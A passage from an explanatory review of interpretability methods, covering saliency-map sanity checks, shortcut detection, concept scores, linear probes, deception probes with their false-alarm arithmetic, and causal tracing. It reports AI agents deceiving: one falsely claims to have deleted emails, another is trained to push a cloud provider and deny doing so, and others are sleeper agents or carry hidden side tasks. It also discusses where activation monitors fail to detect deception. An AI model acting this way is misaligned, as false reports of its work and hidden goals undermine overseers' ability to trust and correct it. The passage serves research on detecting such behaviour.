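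A single case can support a narrower claim. If erasing a watermark from one photograph changes the model's answer, the model sometimes uses watermarks, but this one result doesn't show how often. A heatmap that doesn't highlight a watermark doesn't prove that the model never uses them.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

For some methods, even the claim about one prediction is in doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output. After 17 rounds, nothing the model had learned was left. After each round, they redrew the heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

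Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from *Grad-CAM*, a method popular in medical imaging that draws a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. *Guided backpropagation*, which sets negative values to zero while it computes the gradient, gave nearly the same picture throughout.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds, although the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once. The formula multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

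In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new models to memorise them. These models matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. On handwritten digits, the guided backpropagation maps still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have taken them as evidence that the model was sound. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to the maps from some of the methods.

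*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes these tests depends on the images. Its test pictures contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, but only one determined the label. On those pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random model. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

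### Looking for an unknown shortcut

People often use heatmaps to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in the training data. Working with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

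They then measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is a weak visual similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For images with the tag, the results were:

| Images | Gradient, model relies on tag | Gradient, model ignores tag | Integrated gradients, model relies on tag | Integrated gradients, model ignores tag |
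|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays (bone age) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag matched the ideal slightly better than those of the model that relied on it. A bright tag on one of these maps therefore gave an analyst little reason to conclude anything about the model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

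On images without the tag, the maps could not highlight it. Most methods gave somewhat different maps for the two models, with similarities of 0.35–0.39 on the hand X-rays, but an analyst with only one model has no clean model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective against unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

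### Clustering many heatmaps

The best-known success of heatmaps relied on many of them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied an older kind of image classifier, trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognised horses almost as well as a neural network did, with average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%. But for some horse photographs, its heatmaps centred on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About 20% of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

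The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing images. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they cut out the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

To find out what the classifier did across the whole class, they grouped the heatmaps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
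2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and sort them into clusters.
4. Show a person the clusters that stand clearly apart.

For "horse", this gave four strategies: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Unlike single maps, the clusters show roughly how common each strategy is in the dataset and which images it affects. There is about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of six random horse photographs has the tag, but clustering covers every photograph.

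Clustering also showed that the neural network was recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes earlier. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The method works less well on subtle or rare cues. Delzer and Bender tried it on sets of 1,000 images in which the smallest groups had 10 images each. It was accurate when the cue was background brightness. When the cue was a watermark's opacity, the method put 30 images into one of the small groups, and only 6 belonged there. On a hair-colour task where the cue was gender, it often sorted the faces by background colour instead. Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand. They also knew what they were looking for,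 which someone checking a new model wouldn't.

### Testing the shortcut on new data

A cluster only suggests how the model works. To measure how much a shortcut matters, researchers need data in which the cue and the right answer no longer go together.

Chest X-rays are the standard example. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia model that relied on markings specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped the model guess the diagnosis. The model appears to detect pneumonia well on test images from the same hospitals, but testing it on X-rays from other hospitals exposes the shortcut.

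Delzer and Bender's experiment with tissue samples shows how large the difference can be. They used images from two hospitals whose slides had slightly different colours. In the training data, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. The model scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance. On 6,800 test images with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital, it scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing. In the worst of the four combinations of hospital and tissue type (healthy or cancerous), it was right 9.2% of the time.

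These figures describe the model on a stated set of images, which a claim about the model requires. They can reveal even a blur or a faint colour cast, because nobody has to spot the cue in a picture first. But a fall in accuracy at a new hospital could come from the scanner, the patients or the way doctors label the images, and the fall alone doesn't show which. Heatmaps can suggest which cue to test. Editing that cue in many images then gives the share of answers that depend on it, as in the 85% threshold of Adebayo and colleagues.

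### Concept scores for a class of images

Heatmaps show where the model is sensitive, but a bright patch on a zebra could reflect its stripes, its colour or its shape. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced *TCAV* (testing with concept activation vectors) to ask about a named concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst trains a linear probe to tell from the activations at one layer whether an image has stripes. The direction at right angles to the boundary between the probe's two answers becomes the concept vector v. For each zebra photograph, the analyst then computes

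sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v,

where a is the photograph's activation at that layer and ∇S(a) is the gradient of the "zebra" score there. The sensitivity is positive if moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so its unit is a class of images.

A score of 0.9 doesn't show whether a particular photograph is among the 90% or the 10%. It also ignores the size of each sensitivity. If 90 photographs have a sensitivity of +0.01 and 10 have −5, the score is 0.9 although the average sensitivity is −0.49. An analyst can report a single photograph's sensitivity, but this describes the effect of a small change from the present activation, not how much the stripes contributed to the answer.

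In the planted-shortcut tests of Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the analyst tested for them. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the analyst tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's scores for the normal model and the model with the shortcut were too similar to tell apart.

### Do heatmaps help people?

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but the maps often made no difference or made people perform worse. When the task was to judge the AI, benefits usually appeared only where the AI was wrong.

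In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, one of the larger experiments on single predictions, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some people also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. On everyday images, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6% with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 76.1% with the training images. On dog breeds, one type of heatmap lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. A map that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM on both tasks.

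Recent medical results look better, but they are hard to attribute to the heatmaps. In a 2026 study of lung cancer scans, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster. They always read the 912 scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scans twice. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw the plain image, then a heatmap, then the AI's verdict. When the AI was correct, accuracy was significantly higher after the verdict than with the plain image, but by then participants had seen both the heatmap and the AI's answer.

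A saliency map can highlight the right place even when the model's answer is wrong. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a cancer that the AI gave a probability of only 0.087, although its heatmap overlapped the tumour. By contrast, *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) advises radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap is centred beyond the tumour's edge. This advice is based on a difference between correct and incorrect cases as groups. To apply it to one patient, a radiologist would also need to know how often correct predictions have such maps and how often incorrect ones don't.

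Some studies instead measure whether people like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how sufficient each map was and how much they trusted the model's classification. A misleading map could get high ratings on both. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which people predict the AI's answer from heatmaps whose correctness the researchers set at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

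There is less evidence on judging whole models, and it is no more encouraging. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had 796 people use bar charts of attributions to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted rental prices. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random numbers presented as an explanation.

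Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 with no explanation, only the model's predictions, and 3 with either heatmaps or TCAV. When the researchers warned people about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with heatmaps and at 4 with no explanation.

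## Probes: from test-set accuracy to a verdict on one response

TCAV uses a linear probe only to find the direction of a concept such as stripes. More often, researchers use the probe's output itself. They train a probe to detect sentiment, truth or deception in a model's activations, measure its accuracy on a test set, and sometimes then use it to judge single responses.

### How a linear probe works

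For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation at one layer, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most examples with the label "yes" and close to 0 for most with the label "no". The model under study doesn't change.

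Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical curve for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. The model had to judge factual statements under truthful, deceptive or neutral instructions, and the probes predicted whether the instructions called for "True" or "False". The probes did no better than chance in the early layers, then rose in accuracy to a plateau around layer 20.

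The curve shows only where a simple classifier can most easily extract the answer for those statements. It does not show that the model works out its answer by layer 20. Each point describes a layer together with a dataset, and changing the dataset can change the result a great deal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a single deception probe at layer 20 of the same model on ten datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, worse than guessing, on another.

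### Information that a model has but may not use

A probe can also score well because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 labels and keeps it wherever the word appears. The labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label.

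A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because it did almost as well on meaningless labels.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

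*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. One answer is to design the control around a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

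A probe can sometimes predict its target from other information in the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a model in a simple symbolic world represents the path it did not choose. In one version of the experiment, the chosen path was enough to determine the right answer by elimination. In a later version that prevented this, the probe's accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

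Control tasks test the probe. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an older language model from Google:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as whether a word starts a phrase.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction: h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w.
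3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

They also removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations can do damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
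|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, well above the 59.3% from guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal. The damage from removing grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

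Unchanged performance in a removal test doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. The model may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Elazar and colleagues altered the activations just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

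The results are also averages over many words, so gains and losses could cancel out. That seems unlikely for phrase starts, because BERT's probabilities for the possible words hardly changed either.

### Taking a true/false probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction matter to the model, assuming the direction matters at all. They instructed Gemma to answer deceptively on 1,600 factual statements and used a probe at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, described in the background, to divide the activations into 16,384 dictionary features.

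They ranked these dictionary features in two ways. One ranking used how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The other used the gradient, averaged over the statements, to measure how sensitive Gemma's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then subtracted groups of dictionary features from the activations and counted how often Gemma's answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Among equally large groups, removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's output more than the shared features did, so much of what affects this probe has little influence on the answer.

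The 27% figure is the top of the range. When the researchers chose the dictionary features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared group flipped 12.2% of answers, the probe-only group 8.5% and the random group 1.0%. The groups rank in the same order, but the gap between the shared and probe-only groups is much narrower. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

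The probe's direction does matter to Gemma, since removing all of it flipped 18% of answers. Choosing dictionary features by the probe's weights alone failed to find the influential ones, but a selection that also accounted for how strongly each feature fires flipped 17.6% of answers with only 16 features.

Removing the shared group of features mostly pushed Gemma's answers towards "False" and did not make it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A researcher who saw only the flip rate might have called them "deception features".

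A flip rate also describes a set of statements. In that test, 710 of the 800 answers stayed the same. In a breakdown by subject, the rate was 24% for statements about Spanish translations and zero for statements about classes of animals. To find out whether the shared group determined the answer to one particular statement, a researcher has to remove the group for that statement and check whether the answer changes.

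### From token scores to a flagged response

For someone who only wants to detect deception, a probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Simple linear probes identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

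A detector does have to give a verdict on a whole response, though, and a probe gives a separate score for each token. The simplest way to combine them is the mean,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose a response of 200 tokens contains a 10-token lie. The tokens in the lie score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, so the mean is 0.095. If the same lie is part of a 2,000-token response, the mean drops to 0.055, barely above the 0.05 of a fully honest response.

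Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, since the score is 0.95 at either length. But one token that wrongly scores high is then enough to cause a false alarm, and longer responses are more likely to contain one. This is why the false positive rate in the background section rose from 1% per token to 87% per response.

Averaging over a short moving window and taking the highest average is a compromise. With a window of 10 tokens, the lie still scores 0.95, while a single stray token at 0.95 gives only 0.14. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a version of this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short inputs often fail on long ones, partly because of how the token scores are combined.

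The last step is to choose a threshold. Researchers usually run the detector on harmless cases and set the threshold so that it flags a small share of them, such as 1%. A case can be a token, a turn in a conversation, a step taken by an agent, or a whole conversation, so the same 1% allows very different numbers of false alarms depending on which one is counted.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured false alarms per session and detections per chunk (a separate request, action or explanation). Their probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. The units differ here too, but the mismatch is unlikely to exaggerate the probe's performance. A harmful session often contains several harmful chunks and the monitor needs to catch only one, so the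 detection rate per session is probably higher than 93.1%. The 5% already accounts for every chance of a false alarm in a session.

### Probes for deception

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and they write a simple fact, such as a statement about blue whales, as the model's reply. They then train the probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

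Although the training data are simple, the probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on more realistic tests, such as ones in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. But they sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Later work found that they often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect a style of writing.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma with the original pair of instructions and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. They then tried dozens of other pairs, many aimed at a specific type of deception such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

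The 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe after seeing its score. In a fairer test, they generated data for 16 known types of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match.

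In one of their examples, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. Gemma told the truth. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the original probe may respond when the model departs from what its role calls for.

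Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer evidence that one probe can generalize much more widely if its training data is broad enough. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, whereas Natarajan and colleagues used sets of about 200 facts. Some of the new probes also combine many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on AI agents with a hidden side task. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor given only the text of the agent's actions. Probe performance was still improving as training data increased.

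A single probe therefore seems to have failed in the earlier study at least partly because of narrow training. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose a narrower target. Their probes detect statements the model believes to be false, not ones that are true but misleading. The probes score each step separately, and the researchers set the 1% false positive threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the results. They say false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

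They also found that a probe's detection rate can vary within one model. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With customers on the enterprise plan, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt said the customer was on the free plan, the model gave the same denial, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model's free-plan persona may in some sense "believe" it has no hidden goal. On that reading, the probe is working correctly, but a safety team that tested only free accounts would have missed the goal.

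### AgentDecept: detection per run, false alarms per turn

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 477 simulated everyday tasks, like returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Each task put the agent under some pressure, such as a conflicting order or a damaged file. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

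A second language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's, counting only the runs on which it reached a verdict.

Next the researchers tested whether probes could find the deceptive runs. They fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations at layer 27. They scored each run by its highest token score. The probe for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without.

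The first two columns of the table below are published results. The other two are calculations that assume 16 turns in every run, independent false alarms, and 1 deceptive run in 100.

| False positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Flagged runs that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 15% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 28% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 56% | 1.8% |

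Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and their runs average 16 turns. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, a 16-turn honest run has a 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% chance of at least one false alarm.

The last column uses a formula that appears in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). If p is the share of cases that are deceptive, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest cases that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

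pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

Out of 10,000 runs, 100 would be deceptive and the probe would flag 57 of them. It would also flag about 2,734 of the 9,900 honest runs, so 57 of 2,791 flags, or 2%, would be correct. A reader who took the 2% false positive rate to be per run would expect 198 false alarms and think 22% of flags were correct.

The AUROC suggests that the assumption of independence is wrong here. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the deceptive runs score below the threshold. If 28% of the honest runs scored above it, at least 12% of pairs of one deceptive and one honest run would be in the wrong order (0.432 × 0.28), and the AUROC could not exceed 0.88. The AUROC is 0.979, so at most 2.1% of pairs are in the wrong order. If the AUROC was computed from the same run scores, at most about 5% of the honest runs can be above the threshold (0.021 / 0.432).

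The false alarms must therefore have clustered in a few runs, or the harmless turns used to set the threshold must have been harder than those in the honest runs. With 5% of honest runs flagged, about 10% of flags would be correct. With 2% flagged, the lowest rate possible if the harmless turns were typical, 22% of flags would be correct. So the table's estimate that 2% of flags are correct is probably too low, but most flags would still be wrong. Reporting the false positive rate per run would settle the question without a new experiment.

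The other assumptions matter too:

- *How common deception is.* One in 100 is only an illustration. If 24.8% of runs were deceptive, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, and the probe flagged 5% of honest runs, 79% of flags would be correct.
- *The number of turns.* Sixteen is an average over nine models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were shorter. With 10 turns, the chance of a false alarm at 2% per turn falls from 28% to 18%.
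- *The number of deceptive runs.* With only 37, each one changes the detection rate by 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 41–71% for the 56.8%, and 10–34% for the 18.9%.
- *The labels.* They come from a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the detection rate measures agreement with its verdicts.

The activations also come from GLM-4.7-Flash, not from the Gemini models that wrote the transcripts. The probe can therefore detect signs of a false report in GLM's activations, but it can't show what happened inside Gemini when it made the report.

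The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of detector. In the sabotage study, human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged research projects and 17 of 49 harmless ones. If 1 project in 100 were sabotaged, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were attacks. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares one deceptive case with one honest case at a time, regardless of how rare deception is. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) chooses the AUROC for that reason, to measure how well activations separate lies from truth, and leaves strict false positive limits to future work.

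### What a score means for one response

A probe's score can be read as a probability only if the probe is *calibrated*. For a deception probe, this means that about 90% of the responses that score 0.9 are deceptive. Calibration depends on how common deception is in the data.

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. If a probe calibrated on such data gives a response a score of 0.9, the odds of deception are 9 to 1 in that data. If only 1 response in 100 is deceptive in actual use, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that honest responses get the same distribution of scores in both settings, and that deceptive ones do too.

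Even the 8% describes the whole group of responses with that score. An investigator needs evidence about a particular response to reach a verdict on it. In AgentDecept's inbox example, the record of actions shows that the agent deleted nothing.

### Using probes as filters and to measure rates

The strongest case for probes is that many uses don't require them to be right about each response. A probe takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, so it can check every response and pass the doubtful ones to a slower, more accurate method.

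Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts an input that scores below the lower threshold, treats one that scores above the upper threshold as an attack, and asks a language model to decide the cases in between. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The language model decided about 8% of cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a combination beat either method alone. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

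A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a probe flags 57% of deceptive runs and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 runs with 100 deceptive, it flags 57 deceptive runs and 495 honest ones. If the second check catches 90% of the deceptive runs that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the final list has 51 deceptive runs and 5 honest ones. About 91% of the final flags are then correct, provided that the second check doesn't tend to misclassify the same runs as the probe. But the 43 deceptive runs that the probe missed never reach the second check, so the probe's threshold should be low enough to miss very few, even if that means more false alarms at the first stage.

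A safety team may also want to know how often a model deceives without needing to know which responses are deceptive. A detector that makes many mistakes can still answer this, if the team knows how many it makes. The share of responses that it flags is

flagged = tθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate of deception, and t and f are the shares of deceptive and honest responses that the detector flags. Solving for θ gives

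θ = (flagged − f) / (t − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. *AuAu* (2026) uses it to estimate how often models give authoritarian answers. In the example above, the probe flags 5.52% of all runs before the second check. The formula gives (0.0552 − 0.05) / (0.57 − 0.05) = 1%, which is the true rate, even though about 90% of the probe's flags are false alarms.

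The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. With the same number of flags, the estimated share of deceptive runs would be 2.9% if the real false positive rate were 4%, and negative if it were 6%. A sample of 295 honest runs, as in AgentDecept, can measure a 5% false positive rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to detect deception in 1% of runs. Measuring it to within 0.2 points would take about 46,000 honest runs with reliable labels.

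Detections are even less reliable when the behaviour is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the detector is so weak that t and f are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. It also considers another method, which takes the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference in flag rates between that sample and the full data.

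The labelled cases should come from the same mix as the responses that the team wants to measure. For example, the probe caught 94% of the cloud-provider model's false denials to enterprise customers but 2% of the same denials to free customers, so a correction based on enterprise customers would fail if the share of free customers grew.

All the numbers in the formula also have to use the same unit. AgentDecept's published figures don't meet this requirement, because its detection rate is per run and its false positive rate is per turn. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that checks customer transactions, has a similar mismatch, with a detection rate of about 20% per type of defect but flags counted per turn of conversation. The study calculated that if the judge flags one turn in ten, the true rate of defects is between 29% and 56%, but it treats that range as only an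 order-of-magnitude estimate because of the mismatch.

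## Interventions on activations: average effects and effects on one input

An intervention, unlike a probe, changes the model's activations. Its effect can vary from input to input, but most papers report an average. Research on steering vectors and on where language models store facts shows how far the effect on a single input can be from that average.

### Causal tracing

*Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching used to look for the activations that carry a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

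1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the prompt and save the activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. *Noised run.* Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model can't tell what the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. *Restored run.* Repeat the noised run, but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect at token t and layer ℓ is the probability that the restored activation brings back:

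effect(t, ℓ) = p(Seattle | noised subject, activation at t and ℓ restored) − p(Seattle | noised subject).

If the restored run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.6, the effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the probability the noise had removed. The example prompt has nine tokens, so a model with 28 layers would give 252 such effects, all measured on this one prompt.

Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together because restoring a single layer often has little effect. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time, so their figure for layer 6 describes layers 4 to 8.

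In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues averaged tracing effects over many facts and found large effects in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The effects came from the *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. This led to the claim that language models store facts in the MLP weights of those layers.

Meng's group based an editing method, ROME, on this result. ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers.

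The claim about storage goes further than the measurement, because tracing restores activations and the claim is about weights. The average also doesn't show where any particular fact has its largest effect. When Hase and colleagues traced facts one by one in GPT-J, many had their largest effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

### Editing 652 facts one at a time

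If tracing a fact shows where to edit it, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts with the largest tracing effects there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying nine different layers. They measured success by the *rewrite score*,

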